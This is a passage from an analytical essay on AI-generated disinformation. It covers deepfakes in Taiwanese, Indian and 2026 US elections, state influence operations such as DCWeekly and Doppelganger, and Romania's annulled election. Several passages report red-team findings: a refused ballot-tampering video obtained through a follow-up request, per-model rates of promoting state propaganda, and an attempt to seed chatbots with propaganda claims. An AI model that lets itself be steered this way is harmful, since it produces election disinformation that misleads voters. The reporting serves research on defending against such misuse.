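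Readers of the review objected that it covered only fakes somebody had recognised as AI. This is a fair criticism of any attempt to count deepfakes, including Meta's, and the best fakes may be missing from both counts. The objection matters less for the point about cost, since every campaign could afford a deception that cost a few hundred dollars long before 2022. But a few hundred dollars is a lot for a bored teenager, and paying that much for each of ten thousand different versions of a message is prohibitive.

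### What a focus on deception missed in Taiwan and India

Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Propaganda*, looked for uses of AI that a list of deepfakes would leave out. They interviewed 72 people in Taiwan, around its January 2024 election, and in India, just after its election that June. The Taiwanese interviewees were mostly fact-checkers, journalists, officials and others who fight disinformation. In India, they also interviewed the political consultants and influencers who make the material.

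The realistic fakes that almost everyone had expected to discredit candidates did appear, but they were a small part of what people saw. The researchers sorted portrayals of politicians by whether they were flattering or attacking, and whether the use of AI was obvious or hidden.

| | AI use obvious | AI use hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering | "Soft fakes", such as a candidate's cloned voice singing | "Auth fakes", which the candidate has authorised, such as speeches dubbed into other languages |
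| Attacking | "Deep roasts", such as opposition leaders' faces in a Bollywood scene about failure | Deepfakes in the narrow sense, such as a speech altered to include a controversial remark |

Indian creators had practical reasons to keep their use of AI obvious. They feared defamation suits and arrest, and influencers could lose businesses they had spent years building if followers caught them lying. They also found that deception was unnecessary. Ritwick Shrivastav, a consultant who made a deliberately cartoonish image of a candidate, said that people who understood the message "do not care whether the image is real".

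These restraints work only on people with names and reputations to protect. Anonymous troll accounts and content farms, which build up audiences to sell, used AI, among other things, to reword the same message many times so that a coordinated campaign would look like a crowd of individuals and escape spam filters. Researchers call this "AIPasta", after copying and pasting. Many such messages appeared after a government alert in Taiwan mistakenly described a satellite as a missile in its English version. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, compared such floods of messages to an attack that knocks out a website by overloading it.

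AI also removed a clue that Taiwanese fact-checkers had relied on. Propagandists from mainland China used to make mistakes when converting simplified Chinese characters to the traditional ones Taiwan uses. Ethan Tu, the founder of the research group Taiwan AI Labs, noticed a different clue. Some accounts were arguing fluently on a Taiwanese forum and in English about American politics at the same time, which few real people would do.

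The interviews are good evidence of what people made and why. They can't establish how common each use was, because interviewees could describe only what they had noticed or were willing to admit. Daepp and colleagues also didn't measure whether any of this content changed a vote.

### Fakes in later wars

Fakes can be harder to disprove in a war than in an election, because reporters often can't reach the place in question and governments cut off the internet. A lack of other pictures is therefore weaker evidence of a fake than it was for the supposed explosion at the Pentagon. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, several Indian news outlets repeated a deepfake in which a Pakistani military spokesman admitted losing two jets. The next month, during Israel's twelve-day war with Iran, BBC Verify found that the three most popular fake videos had over 100 million views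 in total.

AI images spread again during the 2026 war with Iran. Nobody has measured their effect on belief and behaviour, which can't be inferred from view counts. Nor has anyone shown that a fake led a commander to fire or a government to escalate. This will be hard to find out soon, because the records of what commanders saw and believed are likely to stay secret for years.

### AI advertisements in the 2026 midterms

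By 2025 American politicians were using deepfakes openly. Andrew Cuomo, running for mayor of New York, briefly posted an AI advertisement that attacked Zohran Mamdani with racist stereotypes, according to Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025). Mamdani won the election. In Hungary, the governing party Fidesz used AI content so heavily in the 2026 parliamentary campaign that *Hungary's 2026 Election*, by Krekó, Demény and colleagues, calls it a turning point in campaign strategy.

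The best count of AI-generated advertisements in the American midterms of November 2026 comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a group of academics who track political advertising. They looked for AI disclaimers, followed news reports and had staff flag suspicious footage. By May they had found 33 advertisements made or enhanced with AI, with about $20 million spent on them. The count rose to 164 advertisements and just under $80 million by early September (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*), and to 220 and $137 million by 11 October (Solender, 2026, *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*). Published after the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) takes its final figure from Poynter and notes that 90% of the advertisements came from groups affiliated with the Republicans.

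The total is more than 3,000 times the figure for 2024, mainly because the 2024 figure was tiny, about $50,000 according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). The tracking firm AdImpact had forecast about $10.8 billion of political advertising for the whole 2026 cycle, so known AI advertisements accounted for less than 2%. The true share is higher because some uses of AI go undetected. The total covers what sponsors paid to show the advertisements, not to make them, so it is at best a rough guide to reach.

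Many of the advertisements were closer to the Indian "deep roasts" than to the Slovak recording. In Pennsylvania, a fake Governor Josh Shapiro announced that AI had made the advertisement. In Texas, the campaign of the Republican Ken Paxton showed the Democrat James Talarico drawing in a Bible with crayon and declaring that God was non-binary. Few viewers can have mistaken this for real footage, but it could still persuade them that Talarico despised their religion.

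Others were more deceptive. In Georgia, the Republican Mike Collins's campaign released an AI-generated video of Senator Jon Ossoff appearing to mock farmers and defend a government shutdown, according to CBS News' *Georgia Rep. Mike Collins' campaign uses AI-generated deepfake of Senator Jon Ossoff*. A group in Michigan put the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed in a fake family photograph, though it disclosed its use of AI both in writing and aloud. In the September count, 69% of the advertisements had no AI disclaimer. No federal law required one, but 27 states required some kind of disclosure and four others banned certain political deepfakes.

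Anyone could have made similar material at home. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests of popular AI tools that researchers at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, ran between February and August 2026. All six chatbots in the first test refused to endorse false claims about elections in text, even under pressure. But every tool the researchers asked for fake images, audio or video produced something convincing, including a person stuffing ballots into a drop box and a government memo about millions of ineligible voters. Most of the chatbots then failed to recognise the fakes, even ones they had generated.

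Some refusals were easy to get around. Runway's video tool produced a scene of someone tampering with mail but showed ordinary letters instead of ballots, and Google's Gemini changed the letters to ballots on request. When the researchers repeated the tests in October, ChatGPT had improved, drawing cartoons instead of realistic scenes. But Gemini had stopped adding a visible watermark, and Meta's tool made a fake executive order it had refused to make in April. The tests did not measure what people used the tools for or whether voters believed the results.

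Javaid's headline conclusion, in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026), is that the advertisements didn't work. Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates in the country, won his Senate race, and Ossoff won easily, according to NPR's *Jon Ossoff wins reelection in Georgia, easily defeating Republican Mike Collins* (2026). These results show that a barrage of AI advertisements isn't enough to defeat a candidate, but they don't rule out smaller effects. Republicans lost badly up and down the ballot that year, and both men might have won by more without the fakes.

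A proper test could compare neighbouring counties in different television markets, where people with similar politics can see different advertisements. Researchers have used such comparisons before to estimate the effects of political advertising. Isolating the effect of AI would be harder, because they would need to compare AI advertisements with ordinary ones that made the same attack. A month after the vote, nobody had published such a study. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* suggests that the most important uses of AI in the midterms may not come to light until 2027 or later, just as the Trump campaign's use of social media data in 2016 came to light only afterwards.

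## State influence operations that use generative AI

Voters could usually find out who had paid for the AI advertisements in the 2026 midterms, but a government running a covert operation has to hide its role, as the KGB did with the AIDS story, and still find people who will listen. *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (Hanhijärvi, 2026) reports that networks linked to Russia and China have used AI tools in such operations since at least 2022. The tools have made propaganda much cheaper to produce but have so far done little to attract an audience for it.

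### What the tools supply

Covert influence operations have long needed fluent writers, fake personas to post their work, and often a website that looks like an independent news outlet. AI can supply most of this. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network linked to the Russian group Rybar that used ChatGPT to write and translate its posts. The network also had ChatGPT write batches of short comments. Accounts that seemed to be in different parts of the world then posted them on X and Telegram.

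*Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a review for the research company Graphika, describes a similar network, very likely based in China, with 11 websites and 16 social media accounts. Its operators used AI to summarise and translate articles from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN so that they seemed to come from somewhere else. They also used an image generator to make at least one of the logos, but carelessly left CGTN's logo on some of the pictures.

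Hanhijärvi thinks Chinese operators will benefit more from generative AI than Russian ones, because China has a world-leading AI industry of its own and Russia mostly relies on tools anyone can get. In leaked papers, the Chinese company GoLaxy claims to use AI to profile individuals and write messages tailored to them. As of November 2025, Graphika had seen no compelling evidence of such a campaign.

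Generative AI can write a thousand posts a day for an account, but that doesn't bring it followers or give strangers a reason to believe it. OpenAI (2025) followed up on Stop News, a Russian operation that made videos with an AI newsreader. Its main X account had 172 followers, and none of its posts got more than four retweets. Its 50 YouTube videos did better, with about 255,000 views, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had shared them or the press had cited them.

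### DCWeekly before and after AI

The best evidence of what AI does for a propaganda site comes from DCWeekly, which posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists. The BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed it in December 2023 as part of a Russian operation. The site took most of its articles from other sites so that a few invented stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption, would seem to come from a working newsroom.

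Until September 2023 the operators copied articles almost word for word, largely from RT and the Gateway Pundit, a far-right American site. On 20 September they began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles. Researchers know this because the operators sometimes published the model's notes along with the text. These included a comment that an article favoured Republicans and Trump and portrayed Biden negatively, and scores for the importance of stories, probably meant to help the operators choose which to run.

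Because the switch was sudden, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) could compare the site before and after it in *Generative propaganda: Evidence of AI's impact from a state-backed disinformation campaign*. They collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level after the switch. They left out two quiet months just before the switch, and including them would have made the increase look even bigger. They can't rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time, such as the size of the staff.

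The site also drew on a wider range of sources. It had depended on a few outlets that already had the slant it wanted, but once a model could add the slant, the site could take stories from more mainstream outlets. Wack and colleagues tried to measure the variety with software that estimates what share of each article belongs to each of 28 topics. For each article they calculated the entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share for topic i. An article about a single topic scores zero, and the score rises as the shares become more even.

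The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, but this shows only that individual articles mixed more topics. A site that covered a hundred subjects, one per article, would still score zero, so the change of sources is better evidence of broader coverage.

To test persuasion, the researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, chosen at random from before and after the switch. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the article's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible with both sets. The operators therefore got more than twice as many articles with no clear loss of quality. But the participants had agreed to read the articles, while a real propaganda site has to attract its readers.

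DCWeekly's most successful story was the invented claim that Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of Congress, repeated it on social media while Congress was deciding whether to send Ukraine more aid. Nobody has shown that the story changed any member's vote, and Congress approved the aid the following April after months of delay.

### Which models will help

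GPT-3 is long out of date, and companies now train their models to refuse some political requests. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tests 17 newer models on claims from real campaigns. The researchers' company, pattrn.ai, collects about a million articles and posts a week from outlets and accounts linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian governments. Software picks out new claims that would do serious harm if widely believed, and drops those it finds to be true. The researchers then use four different prompts to ask each model for a social media post supporting the claim, and another model judges whether the post promotes it.

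The models promoted the claims in 9% to 91% of their responses. A plain request to write a post worked better than more elaborate prompts, some of which asked the model to play a news influencer or a campaigner. The most compliant models, three small ones from the French company Mistral, invented details that made the claim worse in more than 60% of their responses.

Some models score well partly because they avoid political topics in general. To check for this, the researchers also asked the models for posts about uncontroversial facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics.

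| Model | Promoted claims from state campaigns | Promoted uncontroversial facts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 9% | 70% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 25% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 44% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (Google) | 63% | 98% |
| Ministral 14B (Mistral) | 91% | 96% |

Kimi K3, a Chinese model, promoted only 24% of well-founded claims critical of China, such as the claim that the army violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests, so some of its apparent safety is censorship.

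Quelle and colleagues used only English prompts, and they think models would comply more often in other languages. They measured whether the models complied, not whether the posts would persuade anyone. An operator needs only one compliant model, and anyone can download several of the more compliant ones and run them privately. Stricter models therefore can't stop a determined government from using AI. They may still make its work riskier, since a company that hosts a model can watch for misuse, whereas nobody monitors a model that runs on the operator's own computers.

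### More content, few readers

Sadek and Fulde-Hardy studied nine covert operations, mostly Russian or Chinese, and found that generative AI had made them faster and bigger but not better. Researchers had expected it to make such operations more convincing. The operators published text with broken grammar, profile pictures that still had the AI company's watermark, and videos with stiff artificial presenters. A Russian network called CopyCop set up more than 200 websites in 2025. Another Russian operation made a fake documentary about the Paris Olympics with an imitation of Tom Cruise's voice. Judging by likes, comments and shares, few real people showed interest in most of this material.

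Shadow Play, a pro-China network of at least 30 YouTube channels, is harder to dismiss because its videos had 120 million views and its channels had 730,000 subscribers. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy discount these figures because some videos had no comments and others had comments that were probably fake. This suggests that many of the views may have been fake too, but many people watch videos without commenting.

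As with counts of deepfakes, the best work may be missing from Graphika's review, because careless operators are easier to catch.

The widest count comes from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS, 2026), which recorded 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation in 2025. AI was used in 147 of them (27%), up from 41 the year before. This is good evidence that AI has become routine, but the uses counted range from cloning a politician's voice to translating an article. The service says its sample is not representative. It doesn't monitor every region or language, and 88% of the posts and other items it recorded were on X, partly because X's data are easier to get.

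In the foreword, the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, writes that the use of AI has "increased exponentially", but the analysts' own chapter reports that much of the AI material was of low quality, that it drew little genuine engagement, and that its overall impact was limited. The 27% figure alone is therefore a misleading guide to impact, as is the figure of 126 million Facebook users who could have seen Russian posts before the 2016 election.

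The Russian Pravda network, which the EEAS calls Portal Kombat, published more than 3.6 million articles on about 150 sites in 2024. Some of these articles may be intended for chatbots rather than people. Analysts suspect that the network is trying to get chatbots to learn its claims and repeat them.

### What Doppelganger told its paymasters

Hardly anyone read the propaganda from Doppelganger, a Russian operation that started in 2022. Files from inside the operation suggest that the government kept paying for it because the people selling it were good at making it look successful. Two Moscow contractors, the Social Design Agency and Struktura, copied the websites of newspapers and broadcasters such as Bild, the Washington Post and Fox News. Each copy had one planted story, while its other links led to the real site. Staff then posted comments on social media to draw people to the story.

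In August 2024 an anonymous source gave about 3,000 of the Social Design Agency's files to the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung and the Baltic news site Delfi. Thomas Rid, the historian who had warned against exaggerating such operations, studied the files and discussed them in the podcast *Making Sense of the Doppelganger Disinformation Operation, with Thomas Rid* (Jurecic, Rid and Patja, 2024).

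Researchers exposed Doppelganger almost as soon as it began, and the agency behind it used the exposure as advertising. One of the agency's spreadsheets listed 163 press reports about its work. Staff translated the coverage into Russian, sometimes including the newspapers' logos. A promotional video for Putin's office mentioned the exposure in its first sentence, along with Western researchers' name for the operation. In some reports, the agency boasted of its notoriety before giving any figures for what it had done.

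The agency also claimed, without good evidence, that American politicians had amplified its messages. It mostly joined arguments Americans were already having, so a politician who said something similar may never have seen its work. Rid decided that he couldn't accept the agency's claims of credit as proof of anything, just as historians can't accept the Stasi's boasts about AIDS.

The US Justice Department emphasised AI when it announced action against Doppelganger's websites in September 2024. Rid found only one mention of AI in the leaked files, a June 2023 memo with instructions for staff to redo memes in the style of Monet, Gauguin and Kandinsky. The staff may have used AI without recording it, but their logs record many delays and mistakes that suggest people were doing the work by hand.

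Rid also noticed a change since the Cold War, when Soviet officers put great effort into fooling journalists because a real newspaper could carry a false story to a vast audience. The Social Design Agency copied newspapers instead of trying to fool their journalists, so its stories reached only the readers it could find itself.

### Invented journalists in real publications

Other operators still aim for real outlets. In October 2026 OpenAI banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts, one Iranian and one Russian, and described their activities in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*.

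The Iranian group invented seven journalists and offered small and medium-sized publications articles under their names, mostly about the war between the United States and Iran. It used ChatGPT to polish the articles and write the pitches to editors. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles between July 2025 and October 2026, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. One outlet had almost two million Facebook followers. The group also produced batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes, views or replies.

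NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that some of the articles appeared in the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive American site, where anyone can post without an editor's review. But the Middle East Monitor, a publication based in Britain, ran at least 21 articles by four of the invented writers. Nobody knows how many people read the articles or changed their minds because of them.

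The Russian group worked in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. It secretly ran a think tank called the Social Research Center through an invented woman named Mia Clark. The centre hired local researchers, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians, and much of what it published was their original work. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, but also to forge supposedly leaked documents and write scripts for fake recordings. Some of the resulting claims spread widely enough that fact-checkers investigated them and officials issued denials.

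The operators said that in May 2026 they posed as a regional education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine. The events featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader of the 1930s and 1940s whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. Like the Doppelganger contractors, these operators sometimes took credit for things they hadn't done, but a Peruvian news outlet confirmed that one of the school events took place. After the story reached the Polish press, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested refusing entry to people who professed support for Bandera.

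OpenAI rates operations on a six-category scale of how far they spread. It put this operation in Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The hoax led at least one school to hold an event it would not otherwise have held. But a politician's suggestion is far from being law, and the deception in Peru depended on a fake email address, which any forger could have set up twenty years earlier.

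OpenAI found that campaigns that placed stories in established outlets seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts. An established outlet has readers who trust it and a way of reaching them, and AI can't generate either. The KGB wanted its AIDS story in newspapers across Africa and Asia for the same reason. The Internet Research Agency's successors tried something similar in 2020 with a fake news outlet. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes a Chinese operator who placed anti-American articles in mainstream Latin American outlets. OpenAI wrote that the two operations of October 2026 "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

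AI did make the writing easier. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who helped to expose DCWeekly, told NPR that a few years earlier an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to write English that legitimate outlets would publish. Editors can no longer rely on bad English to spot a suspicious article, so they have to check whether its author exists.

### Romania's annulled election

On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent who had praised Putin, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with 23% of the vote. Most polls had put him below 10%, and he had declared zero campaign spending.

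On 4 December President Klaus Iohannis published summaries from the intelligence services. The services alleged that about 25,000 TikTok accounts had become very active in promoting Georgescu in the last two weeks of the campaign, that nearly 800 of them had been almost dormant since 2016, and that one user had paid $381,000 to people who promoted him. They also reported more than 85,000 attempted cyberattacks on election systems, but did not allege that anyone had altered the count. Two days later the Constitutional Court annulled the election, although it had confirmed the first-round result earlier that week and Romanians abroad had already begun voting in the runoff.

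The evidence that somebody had paid to promote Georgescu was fairly strong, which made his declaration that he had spent nothing hard to believe. The evidence that Russia was responsible was much weaker, because the summaries compared the campaign with Russian operations in other countries but did not show who had ordered it. Later in December the investigative site Snoop reported that the National Liberals, a mainstream party, had paid for an influencer campaign that ended up helping Georgescu. The party said it had not intended to help him.

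The judges listed the undisclosed use of AI among their reasons but gave no example. Dormant accounts, paid influencers and coordinated comments all predate generative AI. TikTok's recommendation system, which decides what each user sees, is AI in a broader sense, and it probably helped Georgescu far more than any synthetic video did.

No one has reliably estimated how many votes the campaign won. Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the candidate in third place, so the campaign would have needed to supply roughly a sixth of his 2.1 million votes to get him into the runoff, or fewer if it took them from the candidates just behind him. That is possible, but many Romanians were also fed up with the main parties, and in October the court had barred another far-right candidate, Diana Șoșoacă, whose supporters needed someone else to vote for.

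The annulment had a much larger and more certain effect, because it cancelled more than nine million votes. Its defenders could say that hidden money had made the election unfair, and that cancelling it after Georgescu had won the presidency would have been far worse. But the public had seen little of the evidence. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, said courts should not annul an election on classified intelligence alone.

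Georgescu became more popular, and some polls in early 2025 put him at around 40%. JD Vance, the American vice president, told European leaders that Romania had acted on "flimsy suspicions". Iohannis, who had stayed on past the end of his term, resigned in February under threat of impeachment. In March the authorities barred Georgescu from the new election. George Simion, another far-right candidate, won 41% in the first round. Nicușor Dan, the pro-European mayor of Bucharest, beat Simion in the runoff on 18 May with almost 54%.

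In September 2025 prosecutors charged Georgescu over an alleged plot, which he denies, to stir up violence after the annulment. They also presented more evidence of Russian involvement in the online campaign.

The TikTok campaign was consequential because it led to the annulment, even if it persuaded few voters. The annulment also set a precedent that losing candidates could try to use. Two days after the runoff, Simion asked the Constitutional Court to annul that vote too, alleging foreign interference, and the judges unanimously refused.

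## What the consequential campaigns had in common

The table lists twenty cases in order of date. "Thin" evidence would look much the same if the campaign had had no effect.

| Case | Sponsor | Who voiced the claim | Grievance or wish it met | Duration | Quality of any fake | Highest level of effect with credible evidence | Strength of that evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco industry, from 1954 | Cigarette companies | The companies and scientists they funded | Smokers' wish not to quit | Over 40 years | No fake | Behaviour: more smoking | Fair, size unknown |
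| AIDS story, 1983–87 | KGB | Newspapers, a retired biophysicist | Distrust of Washington and of doctors | About 4 years | Crude | Behaviour: riskier sex, less treatment | Thin |
| RTLM, Rwanda, 1993–94 | Hutu hardliners | Popular radio presenters | Fear of the rebels | 1 year | No fake | Behaviour: killing | Strong |
| Iraq's weapons, 2000–03 | Fabricators and exiles, then governments | Leaders, newspapers | Fear after 11 September | About 3 years | Very crude | Institutional: votes for war | Fair overall, thin for the Niger papers |
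| Anti-Muslim posts, Myanmar, to 2018 | Army, nationalist monks | Celebrity pages, a monk | Fear of Muslims | Years | Real photographs, false captions | Behaviour: 2014 riot | Fair for the riot, thin for 2017 |
| Internet Research Agency, from 2014 | Russian company | Invented Americans | Racial and party divisions | About 3 years | Passable identities | Behaviour: small rallies | Strong |
| Stolen Democratic emails, 2016 | GRU | WikiLeaks, then newspapers | Distrust of Clinton | 5 months | Genuine documents | Institutional: party chair resigned | Strong for that, thin for the election |
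| Papal endorsement, 2016 | Hoax websites | Hoax websites | Wish to see Trump approved | 4 months | Text only | Belief | Fair |
| Stolen-election claim, from 2020 | Trump | Trump, lawyers, television hosts | Anger at losing | Years | Real footage, false description | Behaviour: Capitol attack | Strong |
| Zelensky video, 2022 | Unidentified hackers | An imitation Zelensky | None obvious | 1 day | Poor | Reach | Strong |
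| Doppelganger, from 2022 | Moscow contractors | Copied news sites | Existing political arguments | Years | Copied page designs | Reach, small | Fair |
| Pope's jacket, 2023 | None | Social media users | Liking for a "cool" pope | Days | Good | Belief | Fair |
| Pentagon explosion, 2023 | Unknown | Real and fake news accounts | Traders' nerves | Minutes | Poor | Behaviour: 0.3% dip in shares | Fair |
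| DCWeekly, 2023 | Russian operation | Fake news site, then politicians | Doubts about aid to Ukraine | Months | Fluent text with slips | Belief, in an experiment | Fair |
| Slovak recording, 2023 | Unknown | An imitation party leader | Distrust of politicians | 2 days | Audio with signs of AI | Reach | Fair |
| Biden robocall, 2024 | A consultant | An imitation Biden | None obvious | 1 day | Recognisable voice | Institutional: ban on AI voices | Strong |
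| Springfield pets, 2024 | Trump campaign | Trump and Vance | Anger at immigrants | Weeks | No convincing fake | Behaviour: bomb threats | Strong |
| Georgescu's TikTok campaign, 2024 | Disputed | Influencers, dormant accounts | Anger at the main parties | 2 weeks | No known fake | Institutional: annulled election | Strong for that, thin for votes |
| "False front" operations, 2025–26 | Iranian and Russian operators | Invented journalists, a fake authority | Opposition to two wars | Over a year | Fluent text | Behaviour: a school event | Strong |
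| AI advertisements, 2026 | Campaigns and allies | Campaigns and allies | Party loyalty | Months | Cartoonish to convincing | Reach | Strong |

The Biden robocall and the Romanian TikTok campaign led to institutional outcomes by alarming officials, so we can learn little from them about what makes a falsehood work on its audience. That leaves eight campaigns with credible evidence of a sizeable effect: tobacco, AIDS, Rwanda, Iraq, Myanmar, the stolen emails, the stolen-election claim and Springfield.

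### Testing the shared features

All eight campaigns had an audience ready to believe them. Gerrits, in *Disinformation in International Relations*, argues that disinformation exploits existing divisions rather than creating them, and *From Panic to Policy* likewise suggests that foreign interference depends on doubts people already have about their institutions. But most of the harmless fakes had a receptive audience too, so having one does little to distinguish the consequential campaigns. Jerker Denrell, who studied organisations at Stanford, tells students that all successful executives brush their teeth (Krakovsky, 2004), which is also a trait that successes share with failures.

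Telling people something close to what they already think can limit what a campaign achieves. Lanoszka (2019) points out in *Disinformation in International Politics* that such a claim will at best reinforce their views. This is roughly what happened when the Internet Research Agency's tweets went mostly to strong Republicans.

The eight campaigns also reached people through a speaker or outlet they already paid attention to. RTLM won its listeners with music and gossip before the genocide, and Trump's supporters had followed him for years. The KGB and the GRU had no such audience abroad, so they relied on newspapers that did. *Active Measures and Information Wars* (Leonardson, 2020) describes how the KGB used journalists who were not its agents but were "anti-American enough not to ask too many questions".

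Most of the failed campaigns lacked a trusted speaker. Their sponsors invented people, copied websites or imitated politicians who could deny the fakes the same day. The AI advertisements of 2026 are an exception, since many came from well-known campaigns, but nobody has measured their effect. A trusted speaker doesn't guarantee success, either. Members of Congress repeated DCWeekly's story about Zelensky's yachts, and Congress still approved the aid.

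Studies of other campaigns also suggest that the speaker matters. *Measuring the Effects of Influence Operations* (Bateman, Hickok and colleagues, 2021) summarises a review of 82 studies that compared people exposed to a campaign with people who were not. One study found that changes in the social media activity of the AfD, a German far-right party, had a modest effect on racist violence. In Taiwan, television favourable to Beijing seemed to win votes for the candidates China preferred, but it backfired among viewers who associated the channel with the Chinese government.

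The consequential campaigns did not all involve years of repetition. The tobacco campaign lasted for decades, but the Springfield bomb threats began three days after Vance repeated the rumour, and the Capitol attack came nine weeks after the election. Persistence is also not enough to make a campaign consequential. *Trends in Online Foreign Influence Efforts* (Alizadeh, Martin and Shapiro, 2019) counted 53 covert foreign campaigns since 2014 that lasted 2.2 years on average, and nobody has shown that most of them changed anything.

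Repetition probably helps. In the 82 studies, the clearest effects came from either four to thirty years of exposure to newspapers, radio or television, or a few days of exposure to social media. For example, years of Nazi radio made German soldiers take more risks in combat. No study covered exposure over weeks or months, so nobody knows whether campaigns of that length work less well. *Mass media, propaganda, and social influence*, which reanalysed the same studies, also concludes that influence operations can work, but that the effects are small.

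In all eight campaigns, somebody had a decision to make, but this is partly true by definition, because a falsehood can't change behaviour unless people have some choice about what to do. A more useful comparison is how far each claim had to move people from what they already believed or did. Smokers only had to keep smoking. A member of Congress who already thought Saddam dangerous only had to vote yes. The fake Zelensky told soldiers to surrender to an army that was invading their country, and the fake picture of the pope in a jacket didn't call for any decision. The Slovak and New Hampshire fakes came just before people voted, so they could have influenced a decision, but it is unknown whether they changed what anyone did.

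Weak checking helped several of the campaigns. Analysts accepted Curveball's story, and Facebook had hardly anyone who could read Burmese. Leonardson describes another case, from the 1960s, in which the KGB leaked genuine American plans for nuclear war in Europe with one forged paragraph added. The US government called the papers forgeries but would not say which part was false, for fear of breaking its own secrecy rules, and the papers circulated for years.

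But strong checking did not stop the stolen-election claim, despite the court cases and recounts. It did not stop the Springfield rumour either, though the city had told Vance's staff that it was baseless. In 2020 the checking protected the institutions but persuaded few of the people who wanted the election claim to be true.

Checks can also come too late. According to The New Atlantis, it took a week to disprove an attack that Russia apparently staged with corpses in February 2022, and by then the invasion had begun. Some operations avoid public scrutiny. Rid writes in *What Is Disinformation?* that the KGB called operations that reached their targets privately "silent" measures. He thinks a rumour is harder to dismiss when nobody else can examine it. The forged Niger papers benefited from similar privacy.

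All eight campaigns had a receptive audience, a familiar speaker and a decision they could influence, but not all of them were repeated for years or poorly checked. Of the three shared features, the familiar speaker most clearly distinguishes these campaigns from the ones that failed.

### Would a perfect deepfake have helped?

Suppose the sponsors of the older campaigns had been able to make flawless fake video, audio and documents.

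- **Tobacco:** A fake would probably have done harm. The companies had real scientists and needed only doubt, and a fabricated study would have given their opponents something to disprove.
- **AIDS:** A flawless Fort Detrick memo might have won over some sceptical editors and survived American analysts' search for mistakes. The story reached over 80 countries without one.
- **Rwanda:** A faked recording of rebel leaders planning a massacre might have frightened more people. But RTLM's listeners were already acting on the presenters' word, and many killers joined because someone came to fetch them.
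- **Myanmar:** The army already had photographs of real corpses. AI would only have saved it the trouble of finding them.
- **Iraq:** Better forgeries might have got past the inspectors, but exposing the Niger papers did not delay the war, so this would hardly have changed the outcome.
- **The 2016 leak:** The emails were useful because they were genuine. Forged ones would have let Clinton's campaign discredit the whole collection.
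- **The 2020 election:** Convincing footage of ballot-stuffing might have put more pressure on state officials, which makes this the case where a deepfake could have mattered most. Judges would still have asked who filmed it, and Georgia's hand count would still have shown a Biden win.

These are guesses about events that never happened, and someone else could reasonably conclude that the fakes mattered more in the AIDS and 2020 cases. But it is hard to find a case where the sponsors were held back by a lack of realism. Some Soviet operations hardly needed a fake. Rid describes a 1960 KGB pamphlet about lynchings in the American South, which the KGB distributed in more than a dozen African countries. The lynchings were real, but the pamphlet was falsely presented as the work of a black American activist group.

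Even a convincing fake can have little effect. The AI-generated image of the pope in a puffer jacket looked real, and it changed almost nothing. A deepfake of a trusted leader relies on people's trust in that leader, so however realistic it is, the leader can usually discredit it by denying it, as Zelensky did. A fake that incriminates someone is harder to counter, because people expect a guilty person to deny it too.

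Researchers of online propaganda have come to similar conclusions. Bateman and Jackson write in *Countering Disinformation* (2024) that AI can make false content more realistic and personal, but that this may not be what makes people believe it. Carl Miller of the think tank Demos says in *Mindless Reply* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2024) that influence operations mostly agree with people and flatter them, then try to make use of that.

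A possible counterexample is Russia's false warnings in October 2022 about a Ukrainian "dirty bomb", a device that scatters radioactive material. Polina Sinovets argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) that these warnings risked a war with NATO. The campaign included deepfakes, but Russia's defence minister also made the accusation himself in calls to Western counterparts, whose governments rejected it. If there was a real risk of war, it came mainly from the fact that a nuclear power was making the accusation.

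### The trouble with picking winners

A serious objection to this comparison is that the older campaigns are famous because they mattered, whereas most of the AI fakes are famous because people noticed them. We should therefore expect the older campaigns to look more consequential.

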